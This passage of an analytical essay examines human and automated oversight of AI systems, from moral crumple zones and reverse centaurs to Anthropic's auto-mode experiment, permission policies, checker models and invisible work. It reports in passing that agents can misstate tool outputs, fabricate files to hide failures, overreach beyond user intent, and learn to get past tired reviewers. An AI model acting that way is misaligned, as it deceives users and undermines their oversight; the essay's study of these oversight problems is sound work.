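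### The moral crumple zone

Green's main example of shifted blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers. The chief said the problem was a "horrible investigation", not the technology, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

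The chief had a point, since a department can use an unreliable tool for leads if its detectives then investigate properly, and these detectives had not. But using the tool this way made the detectives' work the only protection against its errors, and the department's leaders had chosen a tool that was nearly always wrong. Green doesn't excuse the staff entirely, but he thinks their share of the blame should depend on whether the agency should have used the algorithm and whether anyone could reasonably have expected them to oversee it.

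In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure despite having had limited control over it. She calls this a moral crumple zone because blaming the person protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled because its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. But the nose rose so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot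 lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so the right action seemed to cause the alarm. The controls also did not show either pilot what the other was doing. All 228 people on board died, four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

American news reports focused on the pilots, who French investigators said had lost "cognitive control" of the situation. Elish points to facts that the reports left out or buried. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses, where they did more monitoring than flying.

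The rules also favoured this verdict. Under US certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, and federal regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. If something goes wrong in the interaction between the pilot and the autopilot, only the pilot can be at fault under these rules. A claims office could do the same by writing in its procedures that the AI proposes and the reviewer decides. Every wrong payment would then be the reviewer's mistake by definition.

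The crash is an imperfect example of blame without control. Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to react and that the aircraft was recoverable for some time. The official report also discussed training and the system's feedback. Her evidence is mostly about how the press and the public, especially in America, assign blame, and she does not try to show that courts do the same.

Something similar may be happening in a real dispute over insurance claims. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, describe a lawsuit that families of deceased patients brought against the American insurer UnitedHealth in 2023. The families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict systematically denied necessary care, and that the company knew the algorithm had a 90% error rate but relied on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing.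 It says the tool served only as a guide and human reviewers made every coverage decision.

The case is unresolved, so the allegations may be wrong. But the defence shows how human reviewers can help a company deflect blame. If people made all the decisions, the algorithm's error rate matters less, and attention moves to staff whose names the patients probably never knew. The company is still responsible for its employees, which limits how much blame it can avoid.

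### The reverse centaur

The pilots Elish described took the blame after an accident. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow thinks some jobs now exist largely so that a person can take the blame. He calls a person assisted by a machine a "centaur", and a machine that uses a person as its assistant a "reverse centaur".

Doctorow (2025), in *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, describes a summer reading guide, published by the media company Hearst, that recommended books a chatbot had invented. The journalist Jason Koebler noticed that the freelance writer named on the list had written almost all of a 64-page supplement. When Koebler compiled similar lists as an intern, he worked with two other interns, an experienced journalist who supervised them, and a fact-checking department. Doctorow concludes that the freelancer could neither have done the work without AI nor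 checked it properly, and that "he was being paid to take the blame for the AI's mistakes".

Doctorow contrasts this with his own use of a transcription program. He ran it on 30 hours of podcasts to find a remark he half remembered, then listened to the recording to check the wording. He had chosen the tool himself, had one quotation to verify, and could take as long as he liked.

The size of the writer's job is documented, but Doctorow infers its purpose. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether the boss told the writer to use AI. The publisher may have wanted cheap copy and given no thought to who would take the blame. A better chatbot would have invented fewer books, but one person still could not have checked 64 pages.

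Defenders of human review can accept almost all of Doctorow's argument. Reviewers who are reverse centaurs with 200 claims a day would be much closer to centaurs if they had 20 and the power to make the AI recheck its sources. Doctorow's complaint is about who sets the workload, and a law such as Colorado's, under which it matters whether the reviewer had enough time, addresses part of it.

### When the AI is an agent

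Mitchell and colleagues think that time alone won't be enough for a reviewer to oversee AI agents. They claim that agents obstruct oversight while they work, and that using them wears down the abilities oversight requires.

They first attribute obstruction to the volume of an agent's work. An agent plans, calls other programs, revises the plan and passes results to other agents faster than a person can follow. Some of what it reports may also be false, since agents can misstate what another program returned or fabricate a file to hide a failure. When several agents share a job, one may fail to pass on a fact that another needed. In a system like Allianz's, the employee would then see a tidy summary without that fact. Someone using an agent for their own work also wants the job finished, and each refusal delays it.

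Some direct evidence supports this part of the case. Dhanorkar and colleagues, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, found that experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other evidence, such as developers' complaints that supervising agents is stultifying, comes from personal accounts.

The claim about lost abilities depends more on extrapolation from older research on automation and from early findings, such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay with AI is different from overseeing an agent. The difference is smaller when the same person uses and checks the agent, the case Mitchell and colleagues have in mind, than when separate reviewers check it, as in a claims office.

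They also describe what they call a potential feedback loop. Suppose a developer trains an agent on people's approvals. A tired reviewer approves whatever reads smoothly, so the training rewards confident, simplified summaries. These are even easier to approve without thinking, and the next round of training rewards them again. The agent learns to get past the reviewer, though nobody intended that. This can happen only if developers treat approvals as a sign of success without checking them against the right answers.

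Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The worry about speed is reasonable, but such rapid change also means that findings about one generation of agents may not hold for the next.

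Despite their slogan, "oversight degrades the overseer", they still recommend human oversight, with measures such as rest breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI. So their criticism, too, is that organisations arrange oversight badly, which leaves open whether a good arrangement would be worthwhile.

### Would blame be clearer without a reviewer?

If a reviewer serves mainly to absorb blame, removing the reviewer might seem to put responsibility back where it belongs. Responsibility did more or less end up there in the case of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that Elish offers as a counterexample to her own idea. In the 1980s it gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The operator could have been blamed but had no way of knowing about the overdoses, and the press and the courts focused on the machine and its manufacturer.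 By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first, investigators had traced the fault to the software.

Even so, so many programmers and executives had contributed to the machine that it was hard to say which of them was responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this "the problem of many hands", and removing a reviewer does nothing to solve it.

An organisation can also blame someone outside it. In its accident reports between 2015 and 2017, Google attributed nearly every collision involving its self-driving test cars to other drivers. Elish noticed that many were rear-end collisions and suggests that the cars may have driven more cautiously than the drivers behind them expected. In a claims office without reviewers, the nearest person to blame would be the claimant. The office could say, correctly in a narrow sense, that the woman with the burst pipe had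 filled in the form wrongly.

### Testing the reviewer before using the algorithm

Green wants an agency's leaders to answer for the decision to use an algorithm. He doesn't want to remove reviewers and let algorithms run alone. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to publish a written justification, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology. City departments must report on a proposed system and get the council's approval.

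The justification would first have to show that the use is acceptable at all. Green would ban some uses, including facial recognition by the police, because greater accuracy or better reviewers would not make them just. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how reliable it has proved for the task and how much individual judgement the decision requires.

| | Little need for judgement | Great need for judgement |
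|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If the agency planned to have people make decisions with the algorithm, it would also have to show that the two work well together. Researchers would first test this in a laboratory with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would use the algorithm. The agency could go ahead only if the results suggested that decisions would improve and that staff could do the oversight expected of them. It would then have to keep monitoring how people use the algorithm, because that changes over time.

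This would make responsibility clearer than either adding or removing a reviewer, because a document would record who chose the system and on what evidence. But an agency that wants an algorithm may write a flattering report, and few members of the public will read it closely. Much of Green's criticism also applies to companies, but an insurer has no council to approve its software, so it could adopt the tests more easily than the vote.

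The proposal also sets the burden of proof unevenly. Where a decision needs a lot of judgement, people keep making it alone until someone shows that the algorithm helps them, although Green cites evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and fairly than public servants. He would answer that such decisions involve more than prediction. According to his table, however, an algorithm that has proved reliable should do most or all of the deciding on a routine claim over spoiled food, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the decisions worse.

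## The case for letting software do the checking

Green would let a trustworthy algorithm decide routine cases almost alone, but even that algorithm would make some mistakes. Some people in the software industry would have a second program look for those mistakes. They argue that human reviewers judge similar cases inconsistently and pay less attention after many approvals, while a program checks the thousandth case the same way as the first. Under their proposal, humans would set limits in advance, review plans and answer for the results.

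In the claims office, a checking program could examine all 1,000 proposals and send the 50 most doubtful to the five reviewers. Each reviewer would then get ten proposals a day, with 48 minutes for each. This helps only if the program picks out the proposals that most need human review.

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which write programs and run commands on a user's computer. A command can delete files or send data elsewhere, so these agents have usually asked the user's permission before acting, often dozens of times a day.

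### Alarms in the emergency room

In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, told the technology site The Register that a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard". The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports his comparison with emergency room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day, respond less reliably after weeks of false alarms, and eventually miss a real emergency. Brandwine expects people who approve an AI agent's actions to start well too, but says "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

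The nurses know that lives depend on them, so telling reviewers to take more care probably won't solve the problem. Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs show which person it was acting for. When an agent's script causes an outage, whoever deployed that agent is responsible, whether or not anyone approved the script. Fixed rules forbid destructive actions, and each agent has a maximum set of permissions.

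Amazon still wants people to approve some actions. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, says a person should make the final decision when an agent could alter valuable live data, move money or send sensitive information outside the organization. It warns that requiring approval for everything leads people to approve by reflex and shifts liability to people "placed in a position to fail". Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon has also added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes since its outages in March 2026.

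AWS would give agents more freedom gradually, one type of operation at a time. The organisation would record what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened next. If the record stayed good, people could move from approving actions beforehand to reviewing them afterwards. The record must include outcomes because a reviewer who approves everything without checking will also produce a long record of agreement with the agent.

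### One dangerous command

The AI company Anthropic has directly compared checking by people with checking by software. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a separate AI model checks actions that would otherwise need the user's permission. The model looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that auto mode would become the default on most of the company's subscription plans, and described an experiment in support of the change.

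A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They worked with the agent in a test environment and answered its requests for permission. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran.

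The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, so we can find how many both stopped and how many neither stopped by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester stopped it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
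| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a human checker to auto mode would have stopped only six more commands, for a total of 943. The testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

The testers also became less likely to stop dangerous commands as a session went on. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while auto mode's rate did not change. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly assigned when each tester saw the dangerous command, so differences between the testers may explain part of the drop.

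Fatigue explains less of this result than Brandwine's argument suggests. Even early in a session, testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands. Some may never have read the requests, and others may not have understood them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, finds that requests for approval show the command but not what it will do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the user can't see the script's contents. A clearer description might help with that, but rest breaks wouldn't.

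### How much the experiment proves

The testers had less to lose than most users, because the files weren't theirs. They may also have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care. Each tester was given only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether some people are consistently good at spotting such commands.

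A buyer would also want to know how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions, which Anthropic does not report. A program that blocked every command would have scored 100%. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of a sample of 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff. But it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. That is a small sample, but these were an agent's own mistakes rather than commands that someone had written for a test.

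Anthropic was changing its product's default and had a commercial interest in the result. It says that customers on its business plans who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. It also chose both the test and the check. Even so, a gap of 75 percentage points is too large for an unrealistic setting alone to explain. The experiment is good evidence that people who answer a stream of technical requests miss most of the dangerous ones, though the exact figure of 13.6% probably won't hold elsewhere.

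Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own setting, and those with riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves.

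Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results, because the experiment tested only people answering many requests, such as the fiftieth of an afternoon, and not people reviewing one important change a week. The advice therefore rests on a reasonable guess that people do better when asked less often.

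### Single actions and whole plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to take a single action, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes.

The 97% doesn't prove much by itself, since most of the actions are probably safe. OpenAI made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that Codex's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the actions it reviews. Fatigue can't explain that rate, because the reviewer is a program. The program also denied 90.3% of test cases in which an agent overreached, although Trębacz and colleagues caution that it does not guarantee security.

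Users reviewing a plan judge whether a whole piece of work is what they want, which they know better than anyone. When they are asked to approve a command, they have to stop halfway through a job and judge its technical consequences. The automated check seems to be better at spotting technical danger than at judging what the user wants. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but had wrongly treated something the user said earlier as permission. It therefore makes sense to ask people what they want and leave routine technical checks to software.

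AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* similarly recommends that, before an agent writes any code, people review a document that sets out what must change and what must stay the same. In the claims office, reviewers might read the AI's plan for food claims after a storm and notice that the AI would refuse anyone without a receipt. Correcting the plan would fix hundreds of decisions at once.

But users may reject a plan without having found an error, because they've changed their mind or prefer another approach, and Anthropic didn't plant bad plans to see how many people would notice. An agent can also depart from a plan after someone approves it, but the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues studied still tended to trust the plan.

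Careful people also divide their attention in this way. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The data are self-reported and the sample isn't representative, but the results suggest that the problem isn't a lack of conscientiousness or awareness. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 47.7% of survey respondents believed they read permission requests carefully.

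Many users avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. An automated check is much easier to justify for these users because they would otherwise have none.

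### Letting people write the rules

If people are poor at approving actions one by one, they could instead decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent as it took 18 everyday actions in a simulated day, such as sending messages and buying things. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

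One group approved or blocked every action, while an AI model reviewed the actions for another. The last group first set rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

The group that wrote the rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than the automated review. People who approved each action did slightly better than the software, but the gap is too small to mean much with so few participants.

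The rule-writers mostly avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most overreaching actions still reached them as individual requests. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, they had approved 133 themselves, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. They answered an average of 10.9 requests, compared with 18 for the people who approved everything, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting the rules.

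This is a problem for the view that people should set the limits, because a limit works only if someone is willing to say "never", and most of these participants preferred to keep their options open. A company might do better, because it can have a specialist write the rules and test them on old cases. Yan's results also suggest that people aren't always much worse than software at approving single actions. Her participants faced only 18 actions, which were everyday matters rather than technical commands.

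### A checker that stops looking

Software can skip a check even though it doesn't get tired. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had one AI model review financial briefs that another had drafted. Each brief contained nine figures about three companies, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the drafts. The reviewing model could look up the correct value of each figure. Under its instructions, a lookup counted as three minutes and a missed error as ten hours.

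In one test, 30% of the draft briefs contained an error. When Lijo told the model this, it let no errors through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it didn't look anything up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Warning the model not to trust the stated rate made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the rate as unverified but still checked nothing.

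The time needed for a full check explains this more simply than automation bias does. Looking up all nine figures took 27 minutes and a missed error lost 600, so a full check was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. At 3% it wasn't, and the model mostly didn't do one. In the tests with a 30% error rate, the model corrected the mistake whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure.

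An office can prevent this by requiring the program to check every figure, which is easier than preventing boredom. In another test, when Lijo gave the model no error rate, it checked every line of all 20 drafts. But managers who wrongly believe their AI rarely makes mistakes may build that belief into the checker. Lijo calculates that they would have to check about 67 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 4.5%. His experiment used one reviewing model, with the costs written into its instructions, and doesn't show how people would behave.

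### A checker that rejects good work

An automated check can also be too strict. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five AI models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements, such as a low price and good service. Some recommendations were correct, and others broke one requirement, with the evidence of the error always visible. The researchers varied whether the customer reviews shown as evidence named the restaurant they described. They also varied the record that came with each recommendation, from none to a detailed account of how the assistant had supposedly verified every requirement.

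The models caught at least 99% of the errors on average with every type of record, so even an impressive record rarely led them to accept bad work. But when the customer reviews didn't name the restaurant, the share of correct recommendations that the models rejected rose from 39% with no record to 60% with the most detailed records. A longer record contains more claims to confirm, and some models treated anything they couldn't confirm as wrong.

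The effect varied a lot among the five models. One went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, and was almost as confident when wrong as when right. The rate rose much less in two of Anthropic's models, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Labelling each review with the restaurant's name reduced false rejections in all five models, but they still rose in the other three as the records became more detailed.

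If a checker in the claims office wrongly rejected 39% of the 950 correct proposals, it would send about 370 of them to the reviewers every day. At 60% it would send 570, and the reviewers would have far less than 48 minutes per file. The 39% and 60% rates come from 19 restaurant tasks and may not apply to claims. Anthropic's rate in another setting was much lower, at 0.4%. But a buyer who asks only how many errors a checker catches could end up with one that makes more work for people.

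Chen and colleagues suggest removing or shortening the record before it reaches the checker. Auto mode already hides the agent's explanations from the checking model so that they can't lead it to approve a bad action.

### The same blind spots

A checker is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the system it checks. If both misread the same kind of invoice, the checker won't catch the error. AWS warns that two sessions of the same model can share blind spots, and recommends using a different model for review where practical. Testing with planted errors may not reveal shared blind spots, because the person who writes the errors may not choose mistakes that both models would make.

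Checking with a different model doesn't help if the necessary fact isn't in the file. Any number of programs could agree to pay the claimant with the burst pipe for only one carpet. Claims are harder to check than commands because an underpayment can look ordinary, while a command to delete a customer database usually looks dangerous.

### Who answers for the checker

A program can't be fired or imprisoned. Satisfice, a software-testing consultancy, quotes the legal scholar Wein, who wrote in 1992 that "we assign liability exclusively to humans". If one program acts, another approves and an outside company supplied both, it may be hard to find a person who controlled the result. AIhub describes this as an accountability vacuum.

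Brandwine would hold the person who deployed the agent responsible. This is clearer than blaming a reviewer who has clicked "approve" 200 times, and it holds someone accountable for a real choice. IBM also wants people to be accountable at every stage of AI development. According to The Next Web, IBM calls relying on a human in the loop "liability laundering".

But Elish's moral crumple zone could move from the reviewer to the employee who deployed the agent. The company may have told everyone to use the agent, and the vendor may have designed its check and made it the default. Holding the employee responsible is fair only if they could limit what the agent did, see what it was doing and undo the damage. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers mentioned at least one of these abilities.

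For many decisions about people, the law also limits how much of the checking a company can leave to software. An insurer that used one program to refuse claims and another to check the refusals would generally still have to offer customers in the EU and the UK a human review.

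## The case that people contribute most through work nobody wrote down

Some anthropologists, sociologists and safety researchers think that people contribute most through unrecorded work, and that managers overlook it because they know the job mainly from its description. The clerk who phoned the claimant about the burst pipe, for example, did so before there was any decision to check. An office can put any number of reviewers and checking programs between the AI and the customer and still have nobody make that call.

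Brown and Duguid (1991) argue in *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice* that the ways people work usually "differ fundamentally" from the ways manuals, training programmes and job descriptions present them, but that organisations tend to rely on those descriptions when they try to improve the work. If so, a company that automates a job from its description will leave out some of the work, and its figures may not show what is missing.

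### Articulation work, invisible work and work as done

The sociologist Anselm Strauss studied hospitals, where one patient's treatment can involve many departments. He used the term "articulation work" for fitting their tasks together, especially when a plan fails. If a scanner breaks down, somebody has to reschedule the patient's operation, warn the surgeon and explain the delay to the family. Each department records its own task, but often nobody records this coordination.

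"Invisible work" is a broader idea. *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (Star and Strauss, 1999) describes several ways work goes unnoticed. A family may treat its cleaner as a "non-person" and notice only the clean house. Patients see their nurse but take much of the nursing for granted. Other work happens backstage, like a performer's practice. Articulation work is often invisible, but project managers do it openly and for a salary.

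Work can also be invisible to some people and obvious to others. Casilli (2025), in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that later researchers have questioned who fails to see it. The clerk's manager didn't know about the phone call, but the claimant and whoever sat at the next desk did.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, argued in *Making Work Visible* (1995) that other people's work looks simpler the further we are from it, which may explain why managers miss so much. She added that in many services "the better the work is done, the less visible it is" to those who benefit. At a law firm she studied, a lawyer thought that entering document details into a database was mindless, but Suchman's team found that the staff who did it had to use judgement.

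Safety researchers such as Erik Hollnagel compare "work as imagined" by the people who write procedures with "work as done". The gap includes the clerk's phone call, but also a clerk approving the last 20 claims on a Friday without reading them. Unrecorded work is only the part of the gap that keeps the organisation running. People may disagree about which part that is, and sometimes find out only when something goes wrong.

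### The copier technicians

In the 1980s, Xerox expected its repair technicians to look up a copier's error code in the manual, follow a chart of tests and replace the part the chart identified. Julian Orr, a colleague of Suchman's, took the technicians' training course and then followed them on their rounds. In *Talking About Machines* (1996), he describes their work as "highly skilled improvisation" that involved the customer as well as the machine.

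Brand's *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine* describes one of the faults the technicians dealt with. Xerox had redesigned a circuit board so that it would no longer burn out when a part called a dicorotron short-circuited. With the new board, the copier shut down instead and displayed the code E053, which had many possible causes. The manual listed parts to replace for E053, but the dicorotrons were not among them. If a technician kept running the machine until it failed, a second code, F066, would occasionally appear, and its instructions led straight to the dicorotrons. Two technicians spent four hours finding this out. One of them then told colleagues, who could check the dicorotrons first the next time they saw an E053.

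Technicians swapped these "war stories" whenever they ate together. According to Geiger's *Talking About Machines by Julian Orr* (2008), novices used the manuals, but other technicians did so only as a last resort.

About half of the problems came from the way customers used the machines, so the technicians had a saying: "Don't fix the machine, fix the customer." They taught customers to describe a fault properly, which made the next diagnosis easier. They worried more about a colleague upsetting one of their customers than damaging a machine.

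When Orr's findings reached headquarters, many managers concluded that the technicians wasted company time chatting, and some proposed cutting back these conversations to save money. The technicians already hid some of their methods. One kept a private sheet of tips for difficult faults and wrote nothing in his official manual, because inspectors who saw notes there might conclude that he gave nonstandard service.

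Orr's colleagues later made a rare measurement of what such knowledge is worth. In France they built Eureka, a database of technicians' tips that their experienced colleagues vetted, and compared 40 technicians who used an early version with 40 similar technicians who didn't. After two months, the Eureka group's parts costs and average service time were about 10% lower, and the other measures did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that some of what the technicians knew was worth money to Xerox. It is weaker evidence about the rest of their unrecorded work, because a tip about paper jams is much easier to write down than a way of calming an angry customer.

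### Doing only what the rules say

Unions have long known that written rules don't describe a job completely, and that following them to the letter disrupts the work. In a work-to-rule, staff do exactly what the rules require and no more, which slows the employer down without a strike. American air traffic controllers did this in the summer of 1968 by strictly applying the official standards for the distance between aircraft. Their union called it Operation Air Safety, and it caused long delays at busy airports, including New York's.

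The normal flow of traffic therefore depended on something outside the rulebook. But a work-to-rule probably exaggerates the value of everyday discretion, because staff who want to put pressure on an employer will choose the slowest reading of each rule. It also doesn't show that the discretion was good. If controllers normally kept traffic moving by letting aircraft fly closer together than the standards allowed, the slower traffic may have been safer.

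### The nurses behind Sepsis Watch

AI can depend on unrecorded work too. In November 2018, Duke University's hospital in North Carolina began using Sepsis Watch, a system that estimates emergency patients' risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can make organs fail. An earlier warning system had produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some patients, and staff had cancelled 86% of its notifications. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, who helped to build Sepsis Watch, describe in *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) how they tried to avoid the same problem. Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team would watch the scores on an iPad and phone the senior emergency doctor about each high-risk patient, and the doctor would decide on treatment. Only about 20% of high-risk warnings were correct, so the nurses would be calling about many false alarms.

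Under this plan, the nurse's job was mainly to pass on the warning. In practice, nurses also read the patient's records before calling the doctor, so they could answer the doctor's questions. Nobody on the design team had planned this.

*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with eight of the nurses and seven of the doctors. Nurses often discussed several patients in one call, avoided calling before a change of shift and asked whether it was a good time. One mentioned something from the records to show that this was not "a cold call". The calls reversed the hospital's usual hierarchy, because nurses were raising a possible diagnosis with senior doctors they often didn't know. One nurse reacted to the plan with "Are you kidding me?", according to *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* (Hao,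 2023).

Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation* (2020), call all this "repair work". They argue that a new AI system breaks working relationships and routines, and that people have to repair them before the system is useful. Those people get little of the credit, which tends to go to the system's builders.

The nurses' work also caused problems. One doctor complained of random calls that were "completely disruptive" and often contained nothing new. Nurses sometimes waited for more information before calling about a patient the model had flagged early, which lost some of the time the warning had gained. Four of the 15 people Sandhu and colleagues interviewed had helped design the programme, so they may have viewed it more favourably.

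Managers at Duke reported that care had improved dramatically. But according to Royer's (2020) summary of Elish and Watkins's study, *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins question whether the app caused the improvement. Regular phone calls might have kept sepsis in doctors' minds whatever the scores were. To find out, Duke would have needed some nurses to make similar calls without the scores.

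Some of the nurses' work has since become official. Sandhu and colleagues list reading the patient's records as a step in the workflow. Duke has also stopped requiring a call when the doctor has already started treatment or clearly ruled out sepsis.

### Six kinds of unrecorded work

The technicians and nurses did several different kinds of work that nobody had written down, and software can take over some kinds more easily than others.

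| Kind | Documented example | In the claims office |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting odd cases | A copier technician looks through discarded copies and finds a different fault from the one the customer reported | A clerk wonders why a burst pipe ruined only a hall carpet |
| Supplying context | A nurse at Duke reads a patient's records before phoning the doctor about a warning | A clerk knows that a flood closed the road to the repair shop that week |
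| Repairing errors | A technician warns colleagues that Xerox taught them to load one kind of paper the wrong way up | A clerk notices that a standard letter gives an old phone number |
| Teaching juniors | Technicians explain difficult faults to each other over breakfast | An experienced clerk shows a new one how to read a builder's estimate |
| Calming customers | A technician reassures a manager who is complaining about a breakdown | A clerk lets an angry caller finish before discussing the policy |
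| Objecting to improper instructions | A welfare officer tells her department that it is demanding money people don't owe | A clerk questions an order to refuse every claim without a receipt |

A company could easily cut the teaching by accident, because the time it takes adds to this year's costs and the benefit comes years later, in someone else's work.

### Objecting to improper instructions

This kind of work is hard to study because few employers would let a researcher watch their staff object to orders. *The looming AI risk* (2026), an essay published by the Swiss business school IMD, argues that this work falls largely to middle managers. Senior leaders set a policy, but middle managers see what it does to particular customers and employees. The essay says middle managers have a duty to own their decisions instead of blaming the algorithm, to recognise cases that nobody anticipated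 when writing the policy, and to speak up when the policy does harm. It concludes that a company that automates middle management risks losing its conscience.

The essay's main example partly counts against it. A 2023 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica found that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna approved an algorithm's refusals in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each case. These doctors had the training and the position to object, but one of them told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit." IMD says companies should give managers time to think and real authority to override the software, and should value those who raise problems. That is sensible advice, but it means that employing managers provides an ethical check only if the company wants one. In Poland's job centres, some managers even discouraged their staff from overriding the algorithm.

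People can also object without changing anything. Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by averaging their annual tax records, and demanded repayment from those who appeared to have received too much. Colleen Taylor, who worked on these cases, wrote to the head of her department in 2017 to warn that the scheme was claiming debts people didn't owe. It continued until 2019, when the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

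Taylor's warning shows both the value of this work and its limits. She saw the fault years before the government admitted it because she handled the cases herself. Her superiors would not have received that warning if software had done her job, but they ignored it, and she had no power to stop the scheme.

### The checking that AI creates

AI also creates unrecorded work. *Botsitting*, by rawveg, describes a survey of 6,000 office workers in the US, the UK and Australia, which the software company Glean published with university researchers in June 2026. On average, the workers estimated that AI saved them 11 hours a week and that they spent 6.4 hours a week giving it context, supervising it and cleaning up its mistakes. Glean's report calls this "botsitting".

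If the workers hadn't already subtracted the 6.4 hours, their net saving was still a substantial 4.6 hours a week. Glean also has an interest in the result, because it sells software that gives AI a company's own information, and the survey suggests that people spend hours doing this by hand.

Such estimates can be badly wrong. In a 2025 experiment by the research group METR, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Coding tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools. But the programmers' error is still a good reason to time people rather than rely on their estimates.

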